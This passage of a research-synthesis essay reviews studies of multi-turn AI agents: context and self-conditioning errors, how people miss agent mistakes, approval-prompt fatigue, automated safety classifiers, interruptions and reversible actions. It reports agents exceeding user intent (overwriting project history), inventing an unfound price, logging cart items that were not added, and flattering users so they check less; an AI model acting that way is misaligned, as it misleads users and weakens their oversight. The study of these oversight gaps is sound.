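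Earlier context hurts an agent's performance partly because the agent loses track of the current request, but it also interferes when the request is clear. In one condition, the software correctly restated the user's current request in every round. On database queries with task switches, this raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached when given the task alone.

Results on the software tasks varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86% to 84% after all six changes, and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76%. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero, but it often used up its limit of 100 tool calls per round, mostly on searching and reading files. The zero may reflect this limit more than confusion about the request, especially as DeepSeek had a limit of 200.

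*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) describes how a model can repeat an old value after the user has corrected it. After a user had changed a price several times, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported one that she had already replaced. Its own earlier replies still contained the old prices, which interfered with the new one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more reliable. In another example from the benchmark, Grok 4.5 recalled that the user had a cat and that lilies are toxic to cats, but recommended other flowers that are also toxic to cats.

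*ToolTurns* (2026) tests agents with tools on an opening request and two follow-ups, which comes closest to the sessions that Zhang and colleagues have in mind. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. Most models' scores fell more at the first follow-up than at the second, and Opus 4.8's score rose 3.2 points from the first to the second. If a growing history were the main cause of the drop, the scores should have kept falling.

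The decline may also be partly an artefact of the scoring. The model that graded the answers did not see the tool results from earlier requests, so an agent that correctly reused one of those results could lose marks for seeming to have made it up, even though sessions are meant to allow such reuse. The size of this effect is unknown.

### When one mistake leads to another

Long tasks would go wrong quite often even if context did no harm. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is

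0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around. If p is the chance that one step succeeds, the number of steps H at which the chance of a flawless run falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance (s = 0.5) of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the task can be about 693 steps long. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

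The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant during the task, but Sinha and colleagues found that it falls. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached. In each round, the user named one word and the model added that word's number to a running total. This takes no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect in the first round, yet fewer than half its runs were still free of mistakes by round 15.

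The decline could have come from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues first gave the models a history in which every earlier answer was correct, so that only length could lower accuracy. Then they inserted wrong answers at different rates. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at round 100, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

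Even the bigger models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect at round 100 with a clean history, got worse as the number of mistakes in it rose. This may be because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and another error is a likely continuation of a record full of errors.

Self-conditioning doesn't change the 37% chance of a flawless run, because it starts only after the first mistake. It increases the number of mistakes that follow. In an invented example, the chance of an error is 1% per step until the first mistake and 5% after it. Over 100 steps, the average number of mistakes is about 2.5, compared with 1 if the chance had stayed at 1%. Among runs with at least one mistake, the average rises from 1.6 to 3.9, so a person who finds one error in such a run should expect to find more.

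Reasoning seems to protect against this. With their thinking mode on, Qwen3 models were just as accurate at round 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, makes models less likely to continue a pattern. The software also removed the models' earlier reasoning from the history, so they worked on each round more independently.

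Yet reasoning models did get lost in Laban and colleagues' conversations, perhaps because the tasks differ. Every round of the adding test contains a complete instruction, and the list of numbers is always available, so a model that works out the answer itself can ignore the bad examples. When an instruction is split across messages, the model's earlier guess fills a gap in the request, and the model has to detect that a later message contradicts that guess.

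There is some evidence of self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated, and looked for agents that kept repeating or building on their own mistakes. They found this in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). They made these judgments by hand, and an agent can repeat a mistake for other reasons, such as a search tool that keeps returning useless results.

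Models did better on the adding test when they were shown only the most recent rounds, much as Microsoft's sample code shows only the most recent steps. But a running total needs nothing older than the last round, while an expense report might depend on something the user wrote an hour ago. Asking models to check their earlier answers helped some at first, but the checks filled up the context window and sometimes contained new errors.

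Deleting the duplicate row for the woman's hotel bill corrects the sheet, but it may not remove every effect of the mistake, because the transcript still shows the agent entering the bill twice. Sinha and colleagues inserted uncorrected errors, so their experiment doesn't show whether a corrected mistake does the same harm. A clear correction might even help by giving the model an example of what to avoid.

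### Long histories

A long history can cause errors even when everything in it is correct. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a database that selects short passages for models to read, but Sinha and colleagues saw the same decline in smaller models when the history contained no errors.

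The effect of a long context depends on the model. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a blog post from March, compares scores on a test in which a model must find one of eight similar items hidden in a very long text. Near one million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. All three could accept about a million tokens, so the advertised size of a context window is a poor guide to how well a model uses it. Newer models have since replaced these, and the scores are probably out of date.

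Length cannot explain most of what Laban and colleagues found. A conversation about Jay's snowballs takes up a tiny part of any context window, and for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two messages were enough to make the results unreliable. A short session can go wrong because of what it contains. In a long one, the model may also overlook something, and compaction may remove an instruction.

### Flattery

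A model's tone can also change over a conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) gave 16 models real conversations up to each user message, had them write the next reply, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge the replies against a list of undesirable behaviours. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th in continuing conversations, mainly because a flattering tone and speech that imitated a human were far more common there.

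The pattern varied by model. Grok 4.7 did best in continuing conversations, failing 20.1% of the checks, and GPT-6 Astra came second with 24.0%. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked about equally well on opening messages and in continuing conversations, so the weakness of the older Claude models is evidently fixable. All 15 models tested in both settings failed at least one check in a larger share of conversations than of opening messages, partly because a conversation has more replies that can fail.

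Giving in to a user who is wrong would do more damage in an expense report than a flattering tone would. But flattery still matters for oversight, because a busy person often reads only the message at the end of a round before deciding whether to check the work. If the agent praises her careful instructions and tells her that everything is in order, she has less reason to open the sheet and find the second hotel bill.

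## Do people following a session notice errors and step in?

The woman has to find the second hotel bill before she can have it removed. The evidence is probably in UFO²'s log, but she has to look in the right place and realize that two rows describe the same stay. Several studies from 2026 found that people often miss errors like this, even when they know software well and have been asked to check.

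### Reading a record and understanding it

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code for its user. The agent shows its plan, each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

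In the first study, participants had the agent do three jobs at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list a recipe site's tuna appetizers, and work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or ask for changes. Even so, the pizza was wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the appetizers in five of ten, and the aquarium savings in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and made an estimate. Three people noticed this, but none of them got to the right answer.

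The record was sometimes wrong. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held two. Noticing a problem also did not always lead participants to step in. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. Some knowingly accepted an imperfect result. One participant got five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough, which is hard to call a failure of oversight.

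Most participants found the display long and repetitive. Eight of the twelve wanted to do something else while the agent ran and then review the result, and a long record is least helpful to someone who has been away.

The obvious remedy is to give people a shorter record. In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave people one of three summaries of jobs the agent had finished: a flowchart of its actions, a short text with links to screenshots, or a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with two wrong answers and one right one.

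| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants saw each summary with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. But the flowchart's poor result is believable, because people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows a sensible order of steps, but the mistake was usually inside one of them.

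In the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one. When they correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, from 73% with the ordinary display to 77% with the new one.

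The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so even that small gain did not come from finding more errors. The two extra correct judgments came from right answers that participants no longer rejected. Among people who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence in it rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale of 1 to 7.

A likely reason is the row of green check marks. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a check mark. Software that builds a checklist from the agent's record would have the same weakness. With only 12 people, the estimates are rough, and the new display could improve accuracy more than the study found, or even reduce it. The conditions were rather favourable for spotting errors, though, because participants knew that their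 job was to judge the answer, had about five minutes for each one, and could use the browser to do the task themselves.

### Mistakes that look like finished work

People are much more likely to catch a mistake when something draws their attention to it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that the automatic checks supplied with the task didn't catch. In the remaining two, it failed those checks, and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

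Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. They readily identified the visible failures, but they almost had to, because they could not move on until the checks passed.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a silent defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix one (79%), they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when people fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they did not, and in the second round it was 4.22 and 3.94. Dissanayake and colleagues describe confidence as flat across tasks but do not report separate figures for correct code or visible failures.

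One silent defect would be at home in an expense report. The agent had to add up a gym member's charges, and its code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Most participants did run some check of their own, but often not one that could expose the defect:

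| What happened with the silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The person relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| The person checked only in a general way, for example by asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| The person tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the person did not recognize it | 5 |
| The person recognized the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
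| The person fixed it | 28 |

More tests would have helped few of these people. They needed a better idea of what might be wrong, which takes knowledge of the task. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

People spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. On the tasks where they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, 62% compared with 43%, probably because they were reading or thinking. Typing speed and mouse movement did not distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. This gives some support to Laux and Ruschemeier's idea of looking at decision times, and it suggests that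 a large number of logged clicks is weak evidence of oversight.

People's alertness may also fade quickly. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is only a hint, but it matches what people told the researchers in earlier interviews. One said they stopped checking once they knew the AI was doing a good job. If an agent enters ten receipts correctly, people may check the eleventh very little.

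People can get better at fixing silent defects. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before they began the next three, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the rise. The 39% average also depends on which defects were chosen, since the share fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task. The stakes were low, as at least one participant pointed out, so people might check real work more carefully.

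### Approval prompts

An approval prompt, such as the safeguard in UFO², draws a person's attention at a particular moment, so she does not have to search a record, but she does have to read the prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

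A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the prompts. It matters more whether the commands people refuse are the dangerous ones, and usage figures cannot show that.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

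The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. A programmer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully, or less carefully under a deadline. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more alert. The report does not give the number of testers who saw the dangerous command late in a session, so the 5% may be based on fairly few people. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was announcing a product that interrupts people less. Still, the rate would have to be several times higher for these prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

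In the same test, Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. On 14 August, the company made this check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. A separate model reviews actions that might do damage and blocks those it classifies as too risky. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval each time.

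Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, which makes this weaker evidence than the experiment.

The automated check can mistake a user's remarks for permission, and a long session contains many remarks that could be misread this way. In Anthropic's earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission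 to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully reviews every action, the automated check is "arguably a regression".

It is probably a clear improvement for the many people who do not. But the improvement comes from taking most of these decisions away from the person, so it does not support the claim that sessions keep her in control.

### Why people stop reading

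In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak support automated review in Cursor, another coding tool, partly because people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them. Cursor has the same commercial interest as Anthropic, but independent researchers see the same behaviour. When researchers for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 people how they handled such prompts, only three said they read them carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to make them go away.

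*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, tiredness or pressure to keep moving, rather than because they trust the agent more. If software that learns from approvals treats each one as a preference, it will grant wider permissions to agents whose users have stopped paying attention.

Users miss some errors partly because the prompts asking for their approval give them too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, with some reports in both groups. Prompts typically show a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine,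 but it runs whatever code the file contains, and even a careful user can't tell from the prompt what that code will do.

An approval prompt for a single action also doesn't show the combined effect of several actions. Opening a salary file may be fine, and so may sending an email, but emailing the salaries may not be. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a prompt that links the proposed action to the relevant earlier ones and shows their combined consequence. A session keeps the history that such a prompt needs, so carried context could directly help the person in charge in such cases.

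### Approving a plan or approving each step

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

That is plausible, but the two rates measure different things. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while they usually refuse a command because it looks harmful or unnecessary. A plan also covers more, so there is more to object to. Anthropic did not plant dangerous plans for reviewers to find, so nobody knows whether they would catch more than 13.6% of the dangerous ones.

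There are good reasons to expect people following a session to notice errors and step in. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the designs in use and finds that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information, while the common prompt that shows a single raw command gives them the least. A plan also comes once, before the work starts, when the person still has the goal in mind.

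Letting an agent act without asking about every step also suits the way people divide the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model classified each decision in them as the user's or Claude's. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt from the user led to around ten actions. If Claude asked about all ten, most of the questions would be about decisions that users have chosen to leave to it and that many of them probably lack the knowledge to make.

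A plan for the expense report might have three lines: collect the receipts, fill in the sheet, and mail it to the manager. The woman would probably object to the third line if she wanted to see the sheet first. But no plan would show her that the agent is going to enter the hotel twice. A plan for the aquarium task wouldn't have mentioned the invented youth price either, because the agent decided to estimate it only after failing to find the real one. The flowchart study also suggests that a sensible plan may make people trust careless work.

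Plan review is therefore good for catching a wrong goal or an unwanted action, but mistakes made while carrying out the plan need another check. Developers seem to have realized this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who revise plans with the agent, configure it in advance to prevent particular mistakes, watch some of its work live and review the result afterwards. Working in rounds allows all of this, but a one-shot agent that presents a plan before it starts would give developers much of the same control.

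### What experienced users do

Anthropic's usage data suggest that people change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. New Claude Code users let the agent act without any approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, while people with about 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40% (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic, February 2026). Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, which is close to a round.

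Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners approve each action, so they rarely have to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Consistent with this, the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advises against rules that require approval for every action.

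The same numbers are also consistent with people paying less attention. People may turn off the prompts because they are tired of them, and then miss most of what happens. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the rise in interruptions, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Even at 9%, people let 91% of turns pass without interrupting. Another 17% of the interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some happened because the person had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

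The data don't show how many errors there were to catch, so they can't settle the question. For example, beginners might face 6 serious errors in 100 turns and interrupt for 3 of them, while experienced users set harder tasks, face 20 and interrupt for 6. Experienced users would then interrupt twice as often but miss a larger share of the errors. Anthropic mentions harder tasks as a possible cause of the rise. It also notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may be people finding the setting they wanted.

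Experienced users are an unusual group too. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the February report had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent or had a bad accident with it may have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions. The averages also do not show whether the people who turned off approval were the ones who interrupted more often.

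Figures from inside Anthropic are also hard to interpret. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct. But Anthropic's August report also found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off, and it seems unlikely that someone was closely watching all of them.

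For approval prompts, fading attention has much stronger support, because the experiment with planted commands tested it directly. Better-aimed supervision is still a reasonable guess about skilled programmers who watch an agent work, since they can run and test the software. It is a weaker guess for an expense report, where often the only way to check a row is to find the receipt again.

### How often should a person check?

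If people can't attend to everything an agent does, they have to choose when to check it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat this as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people use three commercial and open-source agents. Most participants went through the same four stages: they checked whether the final result looked right, diagnosed a problem by going through the steps from the beginning, told the agent how to correct the first wrong step, and waited while it redid the rest.

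The model estimates how much time this cycle takes and looks for the schedule of checks with the lowest total. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. If each step takes the same time to handle, the expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = c + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i) × d + f + (j − m + 1) × r + V(m − 1)]

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. Here c is the time for a check, d the time to inspect one step while looking for the error, f the time to explain the correction, and r the time the agent needs to redo one step. V(x) is the shortest expected time to finish from step x. If every step succeeds with probability p, then P(no error) is p to the power j − i. The program starts at the end of the task and works backwards, choosing the best next check from each point.

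An example with numbers close to those Zhou and colleagues use for image editing shows the trade-off. An agent needs 12 steps and gets each one right 91% of the time, so it gets all 12 right in about 32% of runs (0.91¹²). A check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 seconds and redoing one takes 10. The user can check once at the end, or after steps 4, 8 and 12.

If the agent goes wrong at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds. If she also checks after step 4, it has to redo only three, which takes 30. That saves 80 seconds, while the two extra checks take 20. If the agent goes wrong at step 12, it has to redo one step either way. The extra checks then save the user 24 seconds because she has fewer steps to search, but they take 20 seconds themselves.

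How often to check depends mostly on the agent's accuracy. In a simulated 16-step task, checks are needed after nearly every step when accuracy per step is 70% or less. Above 80%, the number of checks needed drops quickly, and at 99% one check at the end is enough. Checks should be further apart when each one takes longer, when errors are quick to find, or when the agent is quick to redo its work. If one part of the task is especially error-prone, the checks should cluster there.

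To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people from a university community supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did all three kinds of task with a planted error, both with a single check at the end and with intermediate checks scheduled by the model. They also did one run without an error. Tasks took an average of 265 seconds with the single check and 229 seconds with the intermediate checks, a reduction of 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. Almost all of the benefit came from early errors, where the intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29%. They reduced it by about 2% for errors in the middle and increased it by 4.5% for late errors.

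This is decent evidence for splitting a job into rounds and checking the early results. The woman could ask for the list of receipts, check it, and only then have the agent fill in the sheet. But the test measured speed, so it provides little evidence about how many errors people catch. The tasks were also short, and six of every seven runs contained an error, so participants had good reason to stay alert.

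The model also assumes that a person who checks a result always notices if it is wrong. If an agent is right 99% of the time per step, about 15% of 16-step tasks still contain an error, and in the model the person checks each of these tasks once. A perfect reviewer would catch every error. If she caught only 39%, the rate for silent defects in the coding study, she would approve a mistake in about 9% of all tasks. More checks would give her more chances to catch errors, but they might also wear her down, as the 50 prompts seem to have done to Anthropic's testers. The model includes the time each check takes but not its effect on the next one.

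The model also counts only time. Redoing a crop or a colour change takes ten seconds, but an email can't be recalled that way once it is sent. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money, risk and other factors to the model, and requiring some checks for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. In the expense job, that would put a check right before the agent mails the sheet. Given how people treat prompts, the check would work best if it were one of very few and showed her the sheet itself.

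## When a person steps in, does the agent change course, and can it undo what it did?

Suppose the woman spots the second hotel bill and tells the agent to remove it. The agent has to work out which row she means, then change both its plan and the sheet. If it has already emailed the sheet to her manager, it has to deal with that email too. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, messages like hers often rescued a task, but agents failed to act on many of them, and some actions could not be remedied.

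### What a person's help adds

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a browser extension that lets a person and an agent share a task. The agent highlights the button it wants to click and explains why. The extension performs the click within five seconds unless the person objects. She can also pause the agent, do a few steps herself and hand control back. The software adds her steps to the record that the model reads.

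The tasks were 27 jobs from WebArena, a collection of web tasks on test sites, and three of the paper's authors acted as the users:

| Who did the work | Tasks completed | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
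| A person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, the person took only 15.2% of the steps, and the success rate almost doubled. With the much weaker Llama model, the person took nearly half the steps, and the pair did worse than a person working alone. GPT-4o and a person together beat a person alone by less than two tasks out of 27, so the difference may be due to chance.

These supervisors were close to ideal because they had built the tool, watched each step, and could do the tasks themselves. They mostly stepped in when the agent repeated an invalid action or clicked an obviously wrong tab, which is easier to notice than a duplicate hotel bill. They corrected the agent by doing the step for it. GPT-4o took the final step in 52% of the tasks, so the person evidently finished most of the other successful ones. This help was useful, but it provides little evidence of whether an agent changes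 course when someone tells it to.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) comes closer, because its users helped by typing. It reports a test on 162 GAIA questions in which a second language model played the user. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, answered 30.3% of the questions correctly by itself. It reached 51.9% with a simulated user that had a human-written plan for each question, and 42.6% with one that had no such plan but ran on a stronger model, o4-mini.

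The agent asked for help in only 10% of the tasks when the user had notes, and in only 4.3% when the user was the stronger model. But the simulated user also commented on the agent's plan before work began, and gave its own answer if the agent had none. With the notes, it gave its own answer in 18% of the tasks. The whole gain was 21.6 percentage points, so a good part of it could have come from these answers. The published figures do not separate that part from the rest.

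The researchers call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in at any time, while the simulated user mostly waited for a question. This would be right if real users were as attentive and well informed as the simulated one, but the previous section gives reason to doubt that they are.

Ten of the 12 real people who did the pizza, recipe and aquarium jobs changed the plan while the agent was running, with mixed results. One complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four wanted to correct a finished step and rerun the task from there, which the system did not offer.

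### Changing the request halfway

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, measured directly how agents respond to a new message. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 web tasks on a forum, a code-hosting site, an online shop, the shop's back office and a map. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a flawed opening request and a later message that fixed it, and the researchers checked the messages by hand. The later messages are of three types. An addition supplies a missing detail, a revision corrects a wrong one, and a retraction removes a requirement the user no longer wants.

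The researchers first let the agent carry out the opening request to the end and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue. For comparison, they scored the run without the message against the corrected request. The results for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, were:

| Message | Turned failure into success | Turned success into failure | Success either way | Failure either way |
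|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 70 | 1 | 21 | 73 |
| Revision | 86 | 1 | 3 | 75 |
| Retraction | 41 | 6 | 44 | 74 |

(The appendix explains the first two columns the wrong way round for revisions and retractions. The order here follows the paper's main table and its success curves.)

Interrupting the agent did little harm and often helped. Opus 4.5 completed 52% to 55% of the tasks when it received the message. When the message added to the task, the other models completed between 22% (Mistral Large 3) and 44% (Claude Sonnet 4.5). Success rates rose for about ten actions after the message and then levelled off, so an agent that hasn't adapted by then probably won't.

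The comparison favors the agents, though, because each message contained something the agent needed for the right answer, so a run without it was unlikely to do well. The experiment shows how much it helps to get the message, but not how much it hurts to get it late. Measuring that would have required a third run with the complete request from the start. Without that run, we can't tell how many of the 73 double failures were caused by the interruption and how many happened because the task was too hard for the model.

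In one example, a user asked how much longer it takes to walk than to drive to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent opened the map, entered downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point and clicked "Go". The user then added that the trip should start at Randyland, a local art site. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and recalculated the route before answering.

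If a user asks an agent for an October expense report and then says she meant September, the agent might rename the sheet "September" but leave October's receipts in it. Her correction changes one word of the request but makes most of the finished rows wrong. An agent's reply that it has understood is therefore weak evidence that it has changed the work.

Zou and colleagues also inserted the message at different points. Opus 4.5 did better when the message came 80% of the way through (57%) than at 20% (47%), while Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse (42% against 47%). The researchers conclude that late messages hurt smaller models most. That may be true, but their table is poor evidence for it. It lists identical scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 on all five sites at three of the four points, which looks like a copying error. Haiku's 28% at the 60% mark also doesn't match the 37% to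 38% that follows from the paper's other tables.

### Newer models

The models in InterruptBench date from 2025. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 17 coding agents, several of them running much newer models. They stopped each agent partway through a task, saved its history and files, and resumed twice from that point, once with nothing changed and once with something important altered. The unchanged run shows whether the agent could have finished the task without the change, which InterruptBench does not show.

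All 17 agents did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra fell from 67.4% to 24.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 from 62.0% to 18.3%, and Claude Opus 5 from 53.8% to 16.1%. Of the tasks GPT-6 Astra succeeded at without a change, it succeeded at less than a third when there was one.

Many of the 120 scenarios involve changes unrelated to a user's instructions, such as a colleague editing the same code or a tool starting to require a different format. The scenarios most like the woman's message are those in which a new constraint emerges during the work. Huang and colleagues gave credit only if the agent succeeded both with and without the change, or had finished before the change came. By that measure, 13 of the 17 agents scored zero on new constraints, while Fable 5.1 scored 16.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 14.9%.

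Every agent scored zero when earlier evidence had gone out of date, which is another form of the map failure. To pass, an agent had to check the current state again before it edited anything or declared the work finished.

An agent failed if it missed a single check, and the changed runs included extra checks, such as whether it had obtained fresh evidence. Some of the drop is therefore due to stricter scoring. In one case, an agent's code passed the original tests, but the agent failed because it had not rechecked the source and had edited more than it was allowed to. A user might have been satisfied with the result, unless something else later broke.

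The strongest agents did worse when changes came late. GPT-6 Astra scored 20 points lower for changes in the last third of the schedule than in the first third, and Fable 5.1 scored 15 points lower. The old conversation seems to be part of the problem. In a follow-up with five agents, Huang and colleagues announced the change, showed the agent the current state and deleted the dialogue from before the change. Scores rose by 6 to 9 points, though none of the five got above 18%. Each doubling of the limit on how much text the agents could read and write added 0.8 to 2.7 points, up to four million tokens, but raising it further added almost nothing.

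In one scenario, a cancellation arrived after the agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already caused an effect outside its own files. The agent successfully compensated for that effect but failed the check on the work it was supposed to preserve.

### What an agent can take back

Clearing a transcript does not take back an email. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, build a theory on this difference. An agent's context can always go back to an earlier point, while the outside world can go back only as far as its actions allow. They sort actions into four classes:

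| Class | What it means | Example from the expense job |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a receipt |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Adding a row to the sheet |
| Compensable | Nothing undoes it exactly, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Mailing the sheet to the manager |
| Irreversible | There is no remedy, or only a prohibitively expensive one | Paying out the claim |

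"Read-only" would describe this class of actions better than "idempotent." Programmers call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a spreadsheet cell to 40 is idempotent, but it still changes the spreadsheet.

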